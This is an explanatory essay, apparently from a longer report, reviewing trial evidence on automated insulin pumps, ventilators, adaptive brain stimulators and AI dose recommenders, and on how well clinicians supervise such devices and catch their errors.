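A cap on each dose can keep a mistake survivable, but the ordinary doses also need to be good. Researchers have compared devices that choose and deliver treatment with treatment that people mostly direct themselves. Automatic insulin pumps keep glucose in a healthy range for more of the day. In a large trial, patients did about as well with an automatic ventilator as with skilled staff. Most of these devices follow rules that engineers wrote, so the trials are only indirect evidence about trained models. They also provide little evidence about human oversight, because hardly any varied it while keeping the device the same.

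### An insulin pump that sets every dose

The iLet, an insulin pump made by the US company Beta Bionics, gives its user unusually little control over dosing. It starts from her body weight alone and sets every dose from then on. At a meal she tells it whether she is having breakfast, lunch or dinner, and whether she is eating her usual amount of carbohydrate, more than usual, or less. The pump estimates the insulin she needs and delivers about three-quarters of it at once. She can raise or lower the glucose target of 6.7 mmol/L by 0.6 mmol/L (10 mg/dL), but she can't change a dose or order one herself.

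The woman who cut her dinner dose from 8 units to 7 because she had been running couldn't have done that with an iLet. She could have chosen a higher glucose target or reported a smaller meal than she was eating, but both would be imprecise ways to get one unit less.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) describes the pump's main trial, which took place at 16 US centres. Researchers randomly assigned participants aged 6 to 79 to 13 weeks of treatment, with 219 using the iLet and 107 continuing their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months. Time in range is the share of the day that glucose is between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

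| Result | iLet | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, start to end | 7.9% to 7.3% | 7.7% to 7.7% |
| Time in range, before and during the trial | 51% to 65% | 51% to 54% |
| Median time below 3.0 mmol/L | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Episodes of severe low glucose | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Unscheduled visits | 64 | 12 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, iLet users spent about 2.6 more hours a day in range (11 percentage points), and their HbA1c was 0.5 points lower. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and people who started with the highest HbA1c benefited most. Beta Bionics supplied the pumps, and two of the trial's designers worked for the company and owned shares in it, but most of the trial's funding came from public and other outside sources.

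The figures for severe lows are harder to interpret. In this trial, a low was severe if the person was too confused to treat it without someone else's help. Healio's *Bionic pancreas reduces HbA1c, improves time in range in type 1 diabetes* (2022) reports seven episodes among adults using the iLet, or 25.5 per 100 person-years, and two among adults receiving usual treatment.

Thirteen episodes are too few to show whether the pump causes more of them. If the episodes are independent, the true rate with the iLet could be anywhere from less than half to about nine times the rate with usual treatment. Researchers would have to follow about 470 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the table. The trial had only about 56 person-years with the iLet and 28 without it. Russell and colleagues point out that both rates were lower than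 the 24.1 per 100 person-years in a US diabetes registry. This is mildly reassuring, but people who join a trial differ from people in a registry. The nearly equal time below 3.0 mmol/L is better evidence, although a pump could match usual treatment on that measure and still cause a few more emergencies.

The trial also recorded 244 adverse events with the iLet and 10 with usual treatment, but the difference mostly reflects how staff counted them. Nearly all were high glucose after a failure of the infusion set, the thin tube and its fitting under the skin. Staff had to report those failures only in the iLet group. Two children had persistently high glucose because the most insulin the pump's algorithms allowed was too little for them, so doctors also prescribed long-acting insulin.

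Engineers wrote the iLet's dosing algorithms, which then adapt to each user's needs. That makes the pump more like a rule-based device than one with a trained model, though its rule changes over time. The boundary between the two is unclear in the research too. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials, counts adaptive algorithms as AI but doesn't include the iLet trial.

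iLet users did better, but not necessarily because they could no longer interfere with their doses. Control-IQ, the controller that FDA authorised in 2019, also raised time in range by 11 percentage points in its trials, compared with a pump and sensor without automation. Its users still enter the grams of carbohydrate in each meal, so they got a similar gain while keeping some control over their meal doses. The iLet was compared with a better-equipped group, 30% of whom already had partly automated pumps, and it may well be the better device for someone who hates counting carbohydrates. But a supporter of the strict view can accept the iLet's results and still ask why it couldn't have a "give less" button.

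### A neural network that copies a conventional controller

Engineers at the University of Virginia have tested a trained model that delivers insulin directly. The model is a neural network, which is made of many simple connected calculations. The engineers trained it to give the same doses as a conventional controller, which forecasts glucose from equations and repeatedly solves for the best dose. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the training data came from about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller running.

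The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in which 15 adults used a neural-network controller and the original controller in random order during 20-hour sessions at a hotel. Their blood glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and low less than 2% of the time with either. When the researchers ran both controllers on identical inputs, the insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Even if all the differences had gone in the same direction, they would total about 0.6 units over a session.

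The network therefore copied the conventional controller very closely and needed only about a sixth of the computing time, which is useful in a small pump. But the trial couldn't show that a learned rule chooses better doses, because the engineers had trained the network to choose the same doses as the conventional controller. If that controller handles long runs badly, its copy probably does too. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* suggests that machine learning may be used in the near term to make proven controllers more efficient.

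No participant was harmed, but a trial this small was unlikely to reveal a rare danger. Fifteen people used the network for a total of 300 hours. If severe low blood sugar occurred as often as it did with the iLet, researchers would expect one episode in about 165 trials of this size.

The same review by Rodrigues and colleagues covers a smaller trial of AIDANET, a fully automatic system that also uses a neural network to reproduce a conventional controller. Six adults used it at home for a week and spent another week on their own partly automated pumps. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL (9.0 mmol/L) with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL (9.3 mmol/L) with their own pumps. When AIDANET received no information about meals, participants' glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. The researchers monitored safety remotely. With only six participants, they reasonably made no statistical comparison.

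### Insulin delivery without being told about meals

The iLet still needs its user to report meals. Engineers want to drop that step because people forget it or guess badly, and several trials have now dropped it, mostly with conventional controllers.

CamAPS HX, from a group in Cambridge, uses a conventional controller that forecasts glucose, and its users don't count carbohydrates or announce meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a crossover trial in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed kidney dialysis. They spent 20 days on the system and 20 days on conventional insulin treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% without it, and they spent slightly less time with low glucose. One person had a severe low during the automatic period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time.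 Patients who rely on automatic treatment still have to manage their glucose when it stops.

The Cambridge system leaves users some influence. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial in which 24 teenagers could press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the controller more or less aggressive, though the researchers asked them not to do so routinely. A teenager about to play football can press "Ease Off" without working out a dose. This seems a good compromise between the iLet and a pump whose user has to calculate doses.

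Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled 10 randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automatic delivery added about 22 percentage points to time in range, compared with conventional insulin delivery. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out a plan for a longer trial, which should help to show whether such gains last. The plan is to follow 244 adults for 26 weeks, half of them on CamAPS HX.

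Trained models are used more directly to detect meals. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals, some using machine learning and others using fixed rules or equations. The median algorithm had a precision of 93%, so about 7 in every 100 meals it detected had never happened. If a pump gives a full dose for one of these, the user's glucose may fall too low. Detection also typically took 25 to 40 minutes, by which time glucose is already rising. A user who announces dinner as she sits down gives the pump information it would otherwise get late or wrong. Much of this evidence comes from simulated patients.

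Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results, would be a truer test of whether a machine can find better doses than its designers could. Insulin suits the method in theory, because each dose affects the next few hours of glucose, but a program can't be allowed to learn by making mistakes on patients. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that safety and training problems have held back clinical use, and propose a controller with added safeguards. None of the seven randomised trials in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning pump.

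### Ventilators and brain stimulators

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone, and staff normally adjust its settings many times a day. A rule-based mode called INTELLiVENT-ASV makes most of those adjustments itself. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary for intensive-care doctors, explains that the machine uses established formulas to find the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least work. It then adjusts both to keep exhaled carbon dioxide on target, and changes the oxygen and pressure according to the level of oxygen in the blood.

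The ACTiVE trial compared this mode with ordinary ventilation, in which staff followed a strict protocol, at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 602 patients on automatic ventilation and 599 on ordinary ventilation. The main measure was how many of the first 28 days a patient spent alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with the automatic mode and 16.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

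By day 28, 37.2% of patients in the automatic group and 36.5% in the other group had died. Survivors in the automatic group spent an average of 0.7 days longer on the ventilator. Both differences may be due to chance. Fewer patients in the automatic group had dangerously low oxygen (16.0% against 21.1%) or needed rescue measures such as being turned face down (14.4% against 20.3%), but these differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Ventilation quality was better with the automatic mode, but the detailed data for that comparison came from only 13% of patients.

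The trial's results are compatible with a risk of death anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher with automatic ventilation, so The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes its safety is a little too strong. The machine seems to have done about as well as very good care from staff who followed a careful protocol in well-equipped units. A hospital with one nurse for many ventilated patients might gain more from it.

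Automatic ventilation may also free staff for other work. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a trial of the same mode in 24 patients with severe lung failure, found a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours, against 17 with conventional ventilation. Clinicians still supervised these patients. ACTiVE also tested the rule-based device under the supervision of clinicians who knew how to correct it. They chose starting settings to suit the patient's condition, could override them at any time, and decided when to remove the breathing tube.

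Deep brain stimulation reduces tremor and stiffness in people with Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. A conventional stimulator keeps the pulses at the strength a clinician has set, while an adaptive one measures a brain rhythm linked to the symptoms and raises or lowers the strength as the rhythm changes. The devices in the ADAPT-PD trial used one or two thresholds to do this, so they too were rule-based.

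*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* gives a mixed account of that trial. The researchers left about a third of the 68 people who enrolled out of the analysis, because those patients couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor to guide it. Adaptive stimulation was better than continuous stimulation for roughly 45% to 65% of patients, depending on the method of control. Forty-three people chose to stay on it for the longer follow-up. The researchers didn't follow those who went back to continuous stimulation, so the later results come mostly from people who already liked the treatment.

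*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that patients also knew which kind of stimulation they were getting. This matters more here than with insulin, because hope may lead a patient to report feeling steadier but can't by itself lower her HbA1c. In a separate study of eight patients, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, overall well-being improved for the group, but the change was significant in only three individuals. Clinicians had to choose the brain signal and thresholds for each person and correct stimulators that had adapted to electrical interference instead of the disease. ADAPT-PD supports adaptive stimulation for some patients, provided a specialist tunes it and the patient can return to the old setting.

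### Trained models that propose a dose

Trained models appear more often in systems that recommend a dose and leave the decision to a person. The table lists six of these systems. The figures for iNCDSS, ABC4D and PEPPER come from Rodrigues and colleagues. "Last word" means the person who decides whether the patient gets the recommended dose.

| System and participants | How it selects | Compared with | Last word | Result |
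|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNCDSS, hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, 5 days | Trained model | Senior specialists | Doctor | Time in range 76.4% v 73.6%, no worse |
| ADVICE4U, pump users aged 10 to 21, 6 months | Not fully disclosed | Specialist doctors | Clinician | No worse |
| RL-DITR, 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes | Reinforcement learning | Nobody | Clinician | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
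| ABC4D, 33 adults with type 1 diabetes, 12 weeks | Learns from earlier meals | Ordinary dose calculator | Patient | No significant gain |
| PEPPER, adults with type 1 diabetes, 12 weeks | Learns from earlier meals | Ordinary dose calculator | Patient | Time in range 62.5% v 58.4%, not significant |
| Bayesian weekly adviser, 84 adults with type 1 diabetes, 12 weeks | Adaptive statistical algorithm | Ordinary dose calculator | Patient | HbA1c 0.40 points lower |

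In ADVICE4U, a long trial by the standards of this field, software revised participants' pump settings every three weeks. *Artificial intelligence-driven therapeutics for disease modification in type 1 diabetes* reports that their glucose control was no worse than with doctors at specialist centres. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that severe adverse events were less frequent with the software, but that its makers didn't fully disclose the algorithm. It is unclear how much of the software's rule came from data and how much from its designers. That review gives 108 participants, while *Utility and precision evidence of technology* gives 122, perhaps because some dropped out.

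The RL-DITR study is the most direct test of reinforcement learning on patients, but it is weak evidence of benefit. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a clear fall in glucose and no episodes of severely low glucose. However, the study had no comparison group, and people admitted to hospital with high glucose usually improve anyway once they get regular meals, close attention and prompt insulin. The system had performed better than junior and mid-level doctors in an earlier evaluation, but it would take a randomised trial to find out whether patients benefit from that.

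Rodrigues and colleagues conclude from their seven trials that benefit depends less on AI than on how much the system automates. Systems that adjusted insulin directly, or very often, improved some results, but the effects varied more when systems relied on patients to accept advice. In ABC4D, for instance, patients accepted 78.7% of the adaptive system's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator. When they didn't follow the adaptive system's advice, they tended to cut the dose by more than they did with the calculator.

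This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the comparison runs across trials with different patients, devices and control groups. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* also provides evidence against it from a trial outside the seven, in which people who injected their own insulin lowered their HbA1c with weekly advice that they had to carry out themselves. And nobody knows whether the ABC4D patients who cut their doses were wrong to do so, since they may have distrusted good advice or known that they were about to go for a walk.

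One of the seven trials suggests that frequent adjustment matters more than a sophisticated model. Adults with type 2 diabetes told an Amazon Alexa speaker their morning glucose, and it told them how much long-acting insulin to take. It used ordinary dosing rules that clinicians had approved, not a trained model. After eight weeks, 81% of this group had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% of those under standard care. The speaker had changed patients' doses an average of 7.3 times, while clinicians had changed the other group's doses an average of 1.6 times. The trial was small and relied on patients' own reports, but it is encouraging for people who want dosing rules that patients can check.

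### Why these trials don't measure oversight

All these trials compare one package with another. A package includes the device, the people around it, their training and often a new sensor or, as with SEDASYS, a different drug. If patients do better, the trial shows that the package worked, but not which part was responsible.

In a hypothetical trial, patients spend 70% of the time in range with an automatic pump that they supervise, and 60% with their usual treatment. Without supervision, the pump might have achieved 65%, in which case supervision added 5 points, or 73%, in which case users made the treatment slightly worse. The measured gain would be 10 points either way, so people who trust the pump could cite the trial as proof that users should leave the pump alone, and people who don't could cite the trial as proof that supervised automation works.

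The iLet trial comes closest to removing the user's control, but its participants had plenty of human help. Staff phoned them in the first two days and saw them at four scheduled visits. Staff also gave them glucose and ketone meters (ketones build up when the body has too little insulin) and written instructions for dealing with a failed infusion set. Fifty-three of the 219 participants had unscheduled visits as well. Customers who get the same pump by post may have much less support, and the trial can't show how they would do.

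It's hard to tell from a high acceptance rate how carefully doctors check a device's recommendations. Doctors in the iNCDSS trial adopted 98.9% of the software's recommendations. They may have checked each one and found it sound, or got used to clicking "accept". The trial had no group in which the software's doses went straight to the patient, so it can't show whether requiring doctors' approval benefited patients.

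Two trials come closer to isolating the effect of human involvement. In the Pancreas4ALL study (see *Fully closed-loop systems*), 16 teenagers at a residential camp used the same open-source insulin controller in three ways, for three days each and in random order. They entered grams of carbohydrate, entered a rough meal size, or entered nothing. Time in range was about 80% to 83% in all three cases. The design is good, and the results suggest that some of the work users do may be unnecessary. But the researchers varied how much information the teenagers gave the controller, not whether anyone checked or could stop a dose.

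The other trial, which Rodrigues and colleagues include in their review, compared two insulin systems that detect exercise from a smartwatch. One adjusted insulin automatically, while the other first required the user to confirm that she was exercising. Over 76 hours, glucose was in the target range 71.2% of the time with the first system and 75.5% with the second, and low glucose was rare with both. The difference can't be attributed to the confirmation step, because the two systems also calculated insulin differently and the trial was small.

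Some newer systems change the automation and the user's role together. UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes* describes a six-month study in which software retuned an automatic pump every two weeks and users could try out changes on a computer simulation of their own body. The share of time their blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 72% to 77%. The retuning may explain the whole improvement, or people may have made better decisions once they understood their pump. The second explanation would be a reason to help patients understand their treatment, but a study would have to compare the two features to tell which explanation is right.

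### A trial that would measure it

To test oversight, researchers would give everyone the same pump, sensor, dosing model, dose limits and training, and randomly assign only what people do to oversee the device.

| Group | Before a meal dose or large correction | While treatment continues |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user accepts, changes or refuses the dose | The user and a named helper can see what the pump is doing and suspend insulin |
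| Supervision | The pump doses without asking | The user and a named helper can see what the pump is doing and suspend insulin |
| No supervision | The pump doses without asking | Nobody has the job of watching; the pump relies on its limits, fallback mode and emergency alarm |

Comparing the approval group with the supervision group would show the effect of requiring approval when someone is already watching, and comparing the supervision group with the unsupervised group would show the effect of watching alone. The pump would adjust background insulin automatically in all three groups, since nobody can approve a change every five minutes. The researchers would also have to count any harm from doses that are not delivered because a user sleeps through the approval request.

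No ethics committee would let researchers switch off the emergency alarm, so people would still provide some protection even in the unsupervised group. An independent board would need to follow the results and stop any group in which severe lows were clearly more common. The maker would have to keep the model locked throughout, because a model that learned from users' corrections would become a different device in each group.

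Cost probably explains much of why nobody has run such a trial. Detecting a 3-point difference in time in range would take about 250 people per group, if results varied about as much as they did in the iLet trial. Severe lows are much rarer. If there were 15 per 100 person-years without supervision and 10 with it, each group would need nearly 800 people for a year. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for that. It can get its pump authorised by showing that the whole package works, and the trial might show that customers need more help than the advertising suggests.

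A hospital could run a cheaper version with software like iNCDSS, by randomly choosing which recommendations need a doctor's approval and which go straight to the nurse. But if doctors changed only about 11 doses in 1,000, the two groups would get almost identical treatment, and their average glucose would hardly differ however useful approval was. Researchers could learn more by studying the doses doctors changed. Specialists could compare the software's dose with the doctor's, without knowing which was which, and judge both against the patient's condition at the time. If the doctors' changes had mostly prevented dangerously low glucose, approval would be worth keeping even though it almost never changed a dose.

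## Can a person notice a wrong choice in time?

If 11 doses in 1,000 need changing, a doctor has to find those 11 before the drug takes effect. In a simulated ward, intensive-care doctors caught most treatment advice that was grossly wrong, but they had plenty of time and a researcher was asking for their verdict. They also rejected a good deal of sound advice. Most other experiments use written cases, so they are weaker evidence of whether a nurse or parent would notice a mistake by a device that is already treating someone.

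### What it takes to step in successfully

Suppose a pump on a hospital ward starts giving a patient too much insulin. The nurse has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps from one falling glucose line among a dozen, and recognize that the dose is too large rather than a sensible response to the patient's lunch. She needs enough time to act before the insulin does harm, and a control that does what she wants, such as reducing the dose without stopping insulin altogether. The treatment she chooses also has to be better than the pump's. COCIR's three requirements for intervention cover all of these conditions except the last.

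She must manage all five steps to prevent the harm. If she has a 90% chance of managing each step, given that she managed the ones before it, her overall chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A perfect stop button would raise that to only about 66%.

### Twenty-five seconds for each decision

Time runs short quickly when one person supervises several devices. Suppose the nurse has 12 patients, and each patient's device makes a decision every five minutes:

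12 patients × 12 decisions an hour = 144 decisions an hour

3,600 seconds ÷ 144 = 25 seconds for each decision

That assumes she does nothing else. If drug rounds, phone calls and washing patients take up three-quarters of her hour, she has about 6 seconds for each decision.

Doctors in a recent experiment took much longer, with a median of 106 seconds per case (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*). At that speed, 144 decisions would take more than four hours. This comparison exaggerates the problem because the cases were deliberately hard and most adjustments by a pump are small. Even so, nobody could approve every decision at this rate and still look after patients.

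The nurse could instead check only the decisions that the device flags. If it flags one in 20, she has about seven to check each hour and more than eight minutes for each. But she then depends on the device to flag the decisions that might be wrong. If it chooses a plausible overdose without flagging it, the patient receives that dose, because she doesn't see the other 137 decisions made that hour.

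### When supervision adds errors

A supervisor who overrides good choices can add more errors than she removes, depending on how often she overrides them and how often her own choices are wrong. Suppose a trained model is wrong in 1% of its choices. The supervisor catches half of these errors but also overrides some good choices, and a fifth of the treatments she chooses herself are wrong. The table shows the results for 10,000 choices by the model.

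| Step | She overrides 5% of good choices | She overrides 1% of good choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices by the model | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong choices she misses | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong choices she catches but replaces with another wrong one | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
| Good choices she overrides | 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 | 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 |
| Good choices she replaces with a wrong one | 495 × 0.2 = 99 | 99 × 0.2 ≈ 20 |
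| Wrong treatments in the end | 50 + 10 + 99 = 159 (about 1.6%) | 50 + 10 + 20 = 80 (about 0.8%) |

She spots the model's errors equally well in both columns, but supervision helps in the second because she interferes less when nothing is wrong. Supervision breaks even when she spoils about 2% of the good choices. That point falls as the model improves, because she has fewer errors to catch and more good choices to spoil.

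The calculation assumes that she is wrong a fifth of the time in every kind of case, but the cases that the model gets wrong may be harder for her too. If half of her replacements are wrong in those cases, the total in the second column rises from 80 to 95, and supervision hardly helps. Tambone and colleagues call for research on "human–AI error convergence", which presumably means people and models making mistakes in the same cases.

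The manufacturer of a real device would have to measure all four rates in the example: how often the model is wrong in the patients it will treat, how often supervisors catch those errors, how often they override good choices, and how often the choices they substitute are wrong. It should measure the last rate separately for cases where the model was wrong. It would also need to weigh how serious each kind of error is.

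Measuring the share of wrong choices that people catch, to within about 10 percentage points, takes roughly 100 wrong choices. If 1% of choices are wrong, that requires observing 10,000 choices. Twelve devices would produce that many in three days, but the errors might all come from two or three patients, and specialists would have to judge which choices were wrong. A manufacturer could get results faster by planting errors in a simulation, but people who see errors often may watch more carefully than they would on a ward.

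### Doctors judging treatment for sepsis

Much of the research on treatment choices is about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure, called vasopressors. Too much or too little of either can kill a patient, and doctors often disagree about the right amount.

In late 2025, Sivaraman's team gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases, of a kind on which the team's trained model often gave poor advice. Each physician was randomly assigned one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also handled one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

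| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the model would have done alone. They also seemed to do better than physicians without advice, although that difference could be due to chance. These results are encouraging for people who want a competent person to make the final decision.

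The poor advice still influenced physicians. They chose the model's exact treatment 26.8% of the time when they had seen its recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't, and Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference in this influence between good and poor advice. Small adjustments seem to have corrected many decisions. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a little more or less fluid or vasopressor than the model recommended, and those choices were optimal far more often than ones further from the recommendation.

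That result comes from a secondary analysis, but it matters for the design of controls. A nurse who can only accept or stop a treatment can't turn a poor dose into a reasonable one. A control that let her reduce the dose would allow her to use this ability, but the iLet's users don't have such a control.

A supervisor might also discover that a model is wrong by watching how patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this online with 105 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and saw the result after every decision. An AI system had supposedly labelled the patients as highly or poorly sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

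Physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Their ratings of its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 69.5 and 51. The correct answer was 50 for both groups. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was zero, but the averages were 67.6 and 47.2.

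Part of the difficulty was that physicians who followed the labels saw little evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. Someone supervising an automatic pump has the same problem, because she rarely sees what a different dose would have done.

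Vinas and colleagues caution that their task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, so it may have been reasonable to trust the labels at first. The researchers also didn't test labels from a human expert, which the physicians might have trusted just as much.

### Stopping a treatment in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors in a situation closer to supervising an automatic device. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed a recommendation from a supposed AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations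 themselves, four of them safe and two unsafe.

The doctors then had to say whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe treatments and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe treatments because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead. The senior colleague would probably have rejected the treatment, but nobody tested that.

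Conditions were good for catching errors. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had reason to stay alert. On a ward, a wrong dose may be only moderately too high or low, and it may come after several hundred good ones.

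The safe treatments that doctors stopped are harder to judge, because a doctor who rejects one safe dose may choose another that is equally safe, and sepsis has no single agreed dose. But if doctors behaved the same way with a device that was wrong in 1% of its choices, they would stop 83 bad choices and about 2,870 good ones out of every 10,000. Their supervision would then reduce errors only if fewer than about 3% of their replacements were wrong. If a third of the device's choices were wrong, as in the simulation, supervision would reduce errors even if more than half of the replacements were wrong.

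Doctors would probably stop fewer good doses from a device that was nearly always right, but they might also stop fewer bad ones. So a company can't copy the 83% into the risk file for its own device.

Colleagues sometimes influenced the decisions too. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. This rarely worked, but two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe treatment then let it go ahead. Junior doctors were also much more likely than senior ones to want a second opinion (70% against 28%). A hospital that has juniors supervise a device therefore needs a senior doctor they can reach in time.

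### Why diagnosis is an imperfect stand-in

Most research on automation bias has been about diagnosis, and the results vary. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians over-relied on wrong output 23.9% of the time and distrusted correct output 4.6% of the time, but these figures measure stated trust, not action. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of these readings, and pathologists did harm by adopting its error in only 12, by the researchers' strict definition.

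The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) showed clear automation bias about 7% of the time. They were often reluctant to change their first opinion, even when the computer was right. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make its effects worse. There were too few cases to be confident about either result.

Wrong advice from ChatGPT lowered physicians' diagnostic scores in a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice without errors, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The drop was probably larger in the three cases with errors,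 since the average includes three cases without them. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which would also have reduced the measured effect.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues helped make automation bias a worry in medicine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

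In these experiments, a researcher hands the doctor a case and asks for an answer, so the doctor knows when to think. Nobody tells the nurse supervising a treatment device which of her 144 decisions needs attention. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls it a commission error when someone follows wrong advice, and an omission error when someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Diagnostic experiments mainly measure commission errors. With an automatic device, doing nothing means accepting the treatment, so omission errors may matter more.

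Treatment also continues while the supervisor thinks. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again the next day, but insulin keeps acting once delivered. The device can also hide a problem, for example by keeping a bleeding patient's blood pressure normal. On the other hand, a nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is sweating or confused, which someone reading a written case can't. Diagnostic experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people would supervise a device.

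### Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing

There is little evidence that explanations help people catch errors, though it seems reasonable to expect that they would, since understanding is one of the steps in a successful intervention.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support the model's answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

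The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. A physician who was already starting to doubt her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's. Still, the finding is worrying for insulin pumps that display reasons such as "smaller dose because of exercise today", because a plausible reason could make the user less likely to question a wrong dose.

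Eye-tracking evidence from the simulated ward is also discouraging. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to analyse where 19 doctors looked. The doctors' screen showed four explanations with each recommendation, including the patient data that had influenced it most and the predicted change in the risk of death. Doctors looked at the screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They didn't clearly look more at the explanations, although the study was too small to rule out an increase.

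The doctors rated the explanations as useful, giving them an average of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. So a manufacturer that asks users whether they like an explanation learns little about whether it helps them catch mistakes.

An earlier experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors had a similar result. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. The explanation, a simple list of influential factors, made no real difference. The experiment measured how much doctors changed their doses, but not whether they changed them in the right direction.

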